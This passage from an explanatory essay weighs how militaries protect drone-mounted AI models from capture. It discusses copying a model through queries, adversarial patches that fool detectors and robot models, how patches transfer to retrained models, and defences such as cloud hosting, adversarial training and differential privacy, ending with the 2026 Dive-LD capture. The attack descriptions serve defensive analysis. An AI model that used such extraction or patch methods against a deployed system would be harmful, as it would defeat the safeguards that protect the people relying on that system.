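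GovAI suggests that leading American developers may not allow their models to run locally in combat zones because of the risk of theft. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, on its contract with the renamed US Department of Defense, describes the arrangement as cloud-only and states that the company is not deploying its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as those on drones. OpenAI's stated reasons are that such devices could be used in autonomous lethal weapons and that it wants to check for itself that the military respects the agreed limits. It does not cite theft of the weights, though keeping the models in the cloud guards against that too.

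According to GovAI, such restrictions could leave the American military choosing between Chinese models with public weights and less capable American ones.

### Copying a model by questioning it

Neither method stops a captor with a working drone from submitting images, recording the answers, and training his own model to reproduce them. *Cerium* excludes this kind of theft from its threat model because the user of a model has to see its outputs. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* acknowledges that keeping weights on a server will not stop a determined client.

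The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how good a copy the captor wants and what he starts with. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, attackers with a small number of answers made copies about a quarter as accurate as those made from unprotected weights. Those models were classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. Imitating a model that answers open questions would take many more queries, although a captor may care only about its answers on tanks and trucks.

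An attacker who only wants to deceive the model may not need a copy of it. The table combines the earlier results with a server response rate of ten images a second.

| Time before the base cuts the drone off | Queries | What attackers achieved with about that many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 500 | A poor copy of an image classifier |
| 21 minutes | 12,800 | A patch that made a robot fail about half its tasks |
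| 5.7 hours | 204,800 | A patch that made the same robot fail every task |

Nobody could cut off a captor's access to an obfuscated model on board, and only the slow computation would limit how fast he could query it. At 21.6 seconds per answer, 500 queries would take three hours and 204,800 would take 51 days.

Running the model on a remote server gives the army much more control. Each drone identifies itself to the server with a short secret number, which the server can stop accepting at any moment. The server can also limit how many images each drone may send, and refuse requests from a drone that is not where it should be. Withdrawing the number is the rekeying that Kerckhoffs wanted, and it works almost as well here as it does for a radio. The captured drone can no longer use the model, and the captor keeps only the answers he has already collected.

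A base loses little by cutting off a drone on suspicion, much as it loses little by replacing a radio key. If it cuts off every drone after a minute of odd behaviour, it will sometimes cut off a healthy one, but it can restore that drone's access over the next working link.

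## Replacing captured models and fielding models that are safe to lose

A base can block a captured drone from the base's server, but it can't recall a model that the enemy already holds. It can only replace that model on its other drones, as the controller of a radio net replaces a compromised key. A new key works because it is random, so knowing the old key doesn't help the enemy guess it. But a new model does the same job as the old one, usually with the same architecture and many of the same training images, so what the enemy learned from the old model may still apply.

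### Steps after a loss

The army will usually know that a drone is missing. It is harder to tell whether the enemy has extracted the model's weights or is using them, because an adversarial patch that hides a truck from the model sets off no alarm, and the road appears empty. People could review a sample of the images or compare the drone's reports with those of other sensors, but that takes time. The army does better to assume the weights are exposed, as it would assume exposure after losing a radio. It then has to list every platform that carries the lost model or a closely related one.

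The table compares the remaining work for a radio key and for the example fleet's model. The times are invented.

| Step | New radio key | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Note the loss and list who shares the secret | Hours | 1 day |
| Collect and label new images | None | 5 days |
| Generate the key or retrain the model | Under a second | 1 day |
| Test | None | 6 days |
| Distribute | Minutes to hours | 2 days |

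Testing takes longest because a new model can be worse than the old one, whereas one random key is as good as another. A model retrained on autumn images may be worse at recognising vehicles in snow. Distinguishing a 95 per cent detection rate from a 93 per cent one takes over a thousand test images, and the army would need that many for each season, height and vehicle type it cares about.

New models also take longer to distribute than new keys. At 2.1 megabits a second, the poorest connection in the tests of remote models, sending a 1.5-gigabyte model to one drone takes about 95 minutes, while sending a 256-bit key takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. The army could instead send changes to, say, 1 per cent of the weights in under a minute, but a model that is 99 per cent unchanged is likely to keep most of its weaknesses.

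Published figures on how long armed forces take to update fielded models are rare, and they concern adapting models to new surroundings more than replacing captured ones. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven for analysing drone video, said in 2017 that the first five days of a deployment were important for refining an algorithm. Those models ran on analysts' computers, so updates did not have to be loaded onto each drone. Updates to the recognition models on the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater vehicles had taken months, and the Navy's Project AMMO set out to shorten that time.

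With the invented times, the army needs 15 days to replace a model. Suppose the enemy needs ten, five to extract the weights and five to design and issue patches. If the army starts work only after a loss, the enemy can deceive the fleet for five days. The enemy will also probably recover a drone with the new model on the day it enters service. The army would therefore have to replace its model every ten days, whether or not it had noticed a loss. It would need about 36 models a year and would have two in preparation half the time.

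A military could instead train several models in advance and hold them in reserve, much as a unit holds a tape with a month's keys. Replacing a captured model would then take only the two days needed to distribute a new one. This works only if patches designed to fool the old model fail against the reserves.

### Patches that still work on the new model

In the ARMOR experiments with ordinary retraining, an adversarial patch made on the pre-trained detector was about three-quarters as effective against the retrained detector as a patch made on the retrained detector itself. The retraining adapted the detector to a new location and camera angle. A routine update would probably change the model less and leave old patches more effective.

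Training a replacement model from scratch gives only partial protection, because inputs that fool the captured model may also fool the new one. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of a collection of handwritten digits. Images altered to fool one network often fooled a network trained on the other half, though less reliably.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered an explanation in 2019. They altered each picture in a training set slightly until an existing model classified it as a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these pictures still classified 63 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

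The faint patterns that fooled the first model must therefore carry real information about the categories. A model learns them because they help it classify images, and a second model trained on similar images will tend to learn them too. Part of the weakness comes from the images, so training from new random starting weights does not remove that part.

Changing the model's architecture can help. An adversarial patch made on OpenVLA barely affected π0, although newer methods such as *VLA-Hijack* transfer better. Changing the sensor may help more, because a pattern in printed colours can be nearly invisible to a thermal camera, but then the army has to replace hardware as well.

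Retraining can repair a known weakness. If the army recovers an enemy patch, it can paste copies into its training images and teach the model to ignore them. The enemy then captures the new model and designs another patch, which may take minutes on a powerful processor. Each time, the army still has to test the new model and distribute 1.5 gigabytes.

### Different models on different drones

Dividing radios into groups with separate keys limits what one captured radio exposes, and an army could likewise give different models to different groups of drones. Suppose it trains four models separately and gives each to 50 drones. If patches never transferred between models, a patch made on one captured model would affect only a quarter of the fleet.

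Now suppose that a patch has a fraction t of its full effect on the models it was not made for. With m models in equal groups, its average effect across the fleet, compared with a fleet that shares one model, is

1/m + (1 − 1/m) × t

With m = 4 and t = 0.6, this is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. Ten models would lower it only to 0.64, and adding more could never bring it below 0.6. Reducing t therefore helps more than training extra models of the same kind.

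At the 1 per cent daily risk assumed earlier, the enemy has about an 89 per cent chance of recovering all four models within a week. He can then design one patch against all of them. Yanpei Liu and colleagues showed in 2016 that adversarial images designed against several models at once are more likely to fool models the attacker does not have than images designed against one, so a varied fleet may help him prepare for the army's next model.

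Variety can also help operators detect patches, though. If two drones with different models photograph the same truck and only one reports it, an operator has a reason to look and may find a patch that two identical models would both have missed. That may justify fielding two models, but four would require four rounds of training and testing every time.

### What a model must withstand to be safe to lose

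Kerckhoffs's second rule suggests a stricter policy of fielding only models whose capture the army can tolerate. The army would assume from the first day that the enemy has all the model's weights, much as the NSA wrote off its satellite key generators at launch. The model would have to stay accurate when attacked by someone who has the weights, its training data would have to be harmless if recovered, and it would have to give the enemy no ability that he couldn't get elsewhere.

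The four-pixel model used earlier shows how meeting the first requirement can reduce accuracy. Its weights were 0.8, −0.4, 0.6 and −0.2, and changing every pixel by 0.2 lowered its score from 0.4 to 0. A model with weights 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 gives the same score of 0.4 on the same image, but an attacker making changes of the same size can lower it only by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to 0.24. This model is harder to fool because three of the pixels have no effect on its score. If those pixels contain useful information, it will make more mistakes on ordinary images.

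Adversarial training finds such compromises automatically. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as solving

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

For each training image x, adversarial training looks for the small change δ that most increases the error L, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, an ordinary network classified 95.2 per cent of clean pictures correctly, but only 3.5 per cent when an attacker with the weights could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87.3 per cent.

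Progress since then has been slow. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent accuracy under stronger attacks and about 94 per cent on unaltered pictures. They predicted that robustness would level off near 90 per cent however large the models became, partly because some altered pictures no longer look like their original category even to people. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues raised the record to 75.28 per cent, and to 62.12 per cent on ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 categories and smaller changes to the pictures.

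These benchmarks measure faint changes to the whole image, but an enemy is more likely to print a conspicuous patch. ARMOR's own training method is closer to the military problem. It lowered average confidence on clean images by about 0.04, and the best white-box attack still brought average confidence just below the reporting threshold.

A few defences come with a proof. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, masks part of the image in enough different positions that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the model's answers for the masked images differ, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to decide which to trust. On ImageNet it classified 83.9 per cent of clean images correctly. For 62.1 per cent of images, Xiang's team proved that no square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture could change the correct answer, even if the attacker knew everything about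 the system.

This is the kind of guarantee Kerckhoffs wanted, but it covers only one patch of limited size and applies to a classifier that names the main object in a picture. The method is also slow. With 36 mask positions, the example drone would have to run its model at least 36 times in a tenth of a second, or once every 2.8 milliseconds.

### Harmless training data and ordinary abilities

The simplest way to make training data harmless is to leave out anything secret. An army can use public photographs or computer graphics, as the Molniya's makers reportedly did. If it needs secret images, it can use differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can affect the weights. For two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ by one image, it requires

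P(weights | D) ≤ e^ε × P(weights | D′)

plus a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose a captor thinks it equally likely that a certain photograph was or was not in the training data. With ε = 0.5, studying the weights can raise the odds to at most 1.65 to 1, or about 62 per cent. With ε = 8, the limit is almost 3,000 to 1, which formally promises very little, though practical attacks may fall far short of it.

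The usual training method limits how much each image can influence each adjustment of the weights, then adds random noise. Soham De and colleagues at DeepMind measured the resulting loss of accuracy in 2022. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, their model reached 81.4 per cent, well below the 95 per cent that ordinary training gives. When they started from a model already trained on another large collection of images, they reached 83.8 per cent on ImageNet with ε = 0.5 and 86.7 per cent with ε = 8, the latter 4.3 points below the best result without privacy.

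An army retraining a public detector would also start from a trained model, but ImageNet has more than a million training images, while the ARMOR experiments had 780 for the side street. With so few images, the noise is much larger relative to what the model has to learn, so the army should expect to lose more accuracy.

The definition protects single images, but an army usually wants to hide a place. If ten photographs show the same air base, the limit becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 0.5, that is about 148 to 1, and the captor could become more than 99 per cent sure that the base was in the data. The army can treat all the pictures of a site as one example, but this requires more noise. No amount of noise hides the model's purpose. If the model recognises a secret type of enemy launcher, anyone who tests it on pictures of that launcher will find out that the army knows about the launcher.

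The last requirement depends more on the enemy than on the model. Testers can compare the model with the best public alternative on tasks the enemy would want it for, such as finding the army's own vehicles. If it does no better, capturing it gives the enemy nothing new to use. A detector for common trucks might pass this test, but one trained on years of classified radar images would probably fail, and the strict policy would then keep it at the base even if it would be useful at the front.

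### The captured Dive-LD

The American account of a drone lost in September 2026 shows how little an owner's assurance may cover. On 8 September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured a US underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. It was a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre vehicle made by the Californian company Anduril. According to *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026), it can work for up to ten days without returning to base and cost about $2.5 million in 2024.

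The Guards said they had trapped one of the most modern American submarines. Captain Tim Hawkins of US Central Command told Vincent that it was an older model that had broken down more than a day earlier (*U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*, 2026). Naval Today's *Iran captured a Dive-LD* (2026) notes that nobody has independently established how the Iranians recovered it.

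The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* attributes the word "unclassified" to the Navy. But Hawkins is quoted as saying only that the vehicle "neither collected sensitive data nor carried any classified sonar or radar equipment". That covers the sensors and their data but not the software. He does not mention an AI model, so his statement is not evidence that one was aboard, or that its weights were encrypted or harmless. The vehicle's ability to work alone for days does not show that it carried a model either, since conventional navigation software may be enough for a survey.

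The only public remark about the software comes from an outside analyst, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation. In *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (Stone and Jeans, 2026), he says that the software has built-in defences, but that Iranian engineers could definitely copy the mechanical systems. His quoted remarks do not describe the defences. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked on social media that the drone was intact and "still blinking". The joke is weak evidence, but a vehicle that fails with power left in its battery may still have readable data in memory. The drone also drifted for more than a day, so if it had a timer to erase that data, the timer would have had plenty of time to do so.

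Anduril's reply was close to Kerckhoffs's rule. The company told the news site TWZ that it had designed the vehicle for places where loss is "an expected possibility" and that this one had already spent thousands of hours on operations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Seizes $1M+ Advanced US Navy Underwater Drone in Hormuz* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*, also writes that the vehicle was built to be risked, but considers its capture significant. Hawkins said American operations in the area were continuing.

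Both governments have reasons to slant their accounts. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, suggests that the capture could expose navigation data and seabed intelligence, which contradicts Hawkins. The US government has also treated such losses more seriously before. President Obama publicly asked Iran to return an RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011, and in 2022 the Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter when an Iranian vessel tried to tow away one of its surface drones.

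Calling the vehicle "older" is only partly reassuring. Anduril delivered its first Dive-LD to the US Navy in April 2025, less than 18 months before the capture. The Dive-LD also served as the test vehicle for Ghost Shark, a larger Australian underwater drone. No public evidence shows that newer vehicles carry models retrained from an older one, but if they did, capture of the older model could still help an enemy deceive them.

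### Openness and the time that secrecy buys

An army that believed its model was safe to lose could let outsiders examine it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, defend this approach, which they call security by transparency. They accept, as Bellovin did, that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But designers who rely on secrecy may feel safer than they are, and they lose the help of outsiders who would have found flaws, which exist even if nobody has published a way to exploit them. Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI generally and do not ask owners to disclose every detail.

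In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine adversarial defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker who had the model's weights. Seven relied mainly on making the gradient hard to calculate. The researchers found ways around this and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. An army that had secretly adopted one of these defences might have gone on trusting it until an enemy laboratory found the same weakness.

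A strong cipher stays secure even when the enemy knows how it works, but image models are not yet secure against an attacker who has their weights. Such an attacker can still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the images, and nobody knows how to fix this. If an army published its weights, the enemy could start designing adversarial patches before capturing any hardware.

Secrecy protects a model for longer when the force loses platforms less often. For the example fleet of 200 drones, the average wait for the first recoverable loss is little more than a day. A fleet of five large underwater vehicles, each with a 0.1 per cent daily chance of capture, would wait about 200 days on average. Keeping the weights secret takes little effort in both cases, but it gives only the underwater fleet's operator much time to prepare a replacement model.

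An army could also publish its training method and test procedure, so that outside researchers can look for the kind of mistake Athalye and colleagues found, while giving the weights only to its own testers and trusted allies. Those testers should attack the model with full knowledge of it, and commanders should plan on the accuracy it keeps under those attacks. A plan that needs the higher accuracy the model shows against an enemy without the weights can be relied on only until the enemy captures a copy.
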